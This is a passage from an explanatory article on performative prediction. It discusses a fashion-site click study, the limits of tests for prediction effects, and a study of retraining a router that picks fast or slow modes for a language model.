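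Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset designed to study outcome performativity, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated a click as the outcome and an item's position as the prediction, although a position is not a forecast about anyone. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. In random samples of 100,000 records, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. In the women's section, the test found no significant effect in the full dataset and rarely found one in samples from it. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the researchers relied on the same test to conclude that the women's section had no effect.

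A negative result doesn't prove that predictions have no effect. The effect may be too small for the sample to detect, or opposite effects may cancel, as they do for the subscribers. Testing each kind of person separately avoids the cancellation, but then each group needs enough people. The method also requires that people record outcomes correctly and that outcomes arrive promptly. A school that varied its eighth-grade labels would have to wait about four years for an answer.

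### Models trained on data they helped produce

Language models increasingly learn from data that earlier versions wrote or selected. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small case of this, in which a router decides whether the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B should answer a question in a fast or slow mode. For each question, the router draws a mode at random five times, and the language model writes an answer each time. The researchers then retrain the router to predict which mode produced the best answer, judged by correctness minus a small penalty for length. They do not change the language model.

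This system nearly fits the one-person, one-decision form. The question is x, the router's probability of choosing the slow mode is d, and y records whether the slow mode won. The question doesn't depend on the router, and the result doesn't depend on how the router handles other questions. But d can take any value in a range, so the set of decisions isn't small.

The feedback arises because a mode can win only if the router samples it. If both modes were equally good, the slow mode would win with probability d, so every d would be self-confirming. If slow answers always beat fast ones, the slow mode would win unless all five draws were fast, so at d = 50% it would win 97% of the time. The researchers reduce the self-confirmation in the first case by giving clear wins more weight in training.

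The router started from an even split and, once stable, chose the slow mode 53% of the time, while the average score per answer rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Gao and colleagues tested how well standard statistics describe the uncertainty about this stable router. Confidence intervals from a single round of training, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained its parameters only 85% of the time. Intervals that allowed for retraining and feedback contained them 99% of the time. In a simulated lending market with much stronger feedback, the two rates were 4% and 97%.

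Most feedback through text fits the theory less well. If a chatbot picks one of two prepared replies and the user marks it as helpful or not, there is one decision and one yes-or-no outcome. But if the reply itself is the decision, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word replies, and POI-Boost needs a probability for each. A user's next question also depends on the last reply, so decisions change the features. When people publish a model's text and a later model trains on it, one reply can affect many people, and the outcome is more text instead of a yes or no.

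Gao and colleagues tested repeated retraining, not outcome indistinguishability or performative omniprediction, so their results don't show whether those guarantees would hold for a language model. To test this with a similar router, a developer could assign the two modes at random, model the chance of a correct answer in each, and check whether the recommendations remain nearly optimal as the penalty for slow answers changes. In Gao and colleagues' data, the slow mode's average score was higher by 0.60 on mathematics problems and by 0.06 on common-sense questions. If the penalty for each slow answer rose by 0.10, the model should keep recommending the slow mode for mathematics but switch to the fast mode for common-sense questions, without retraining.
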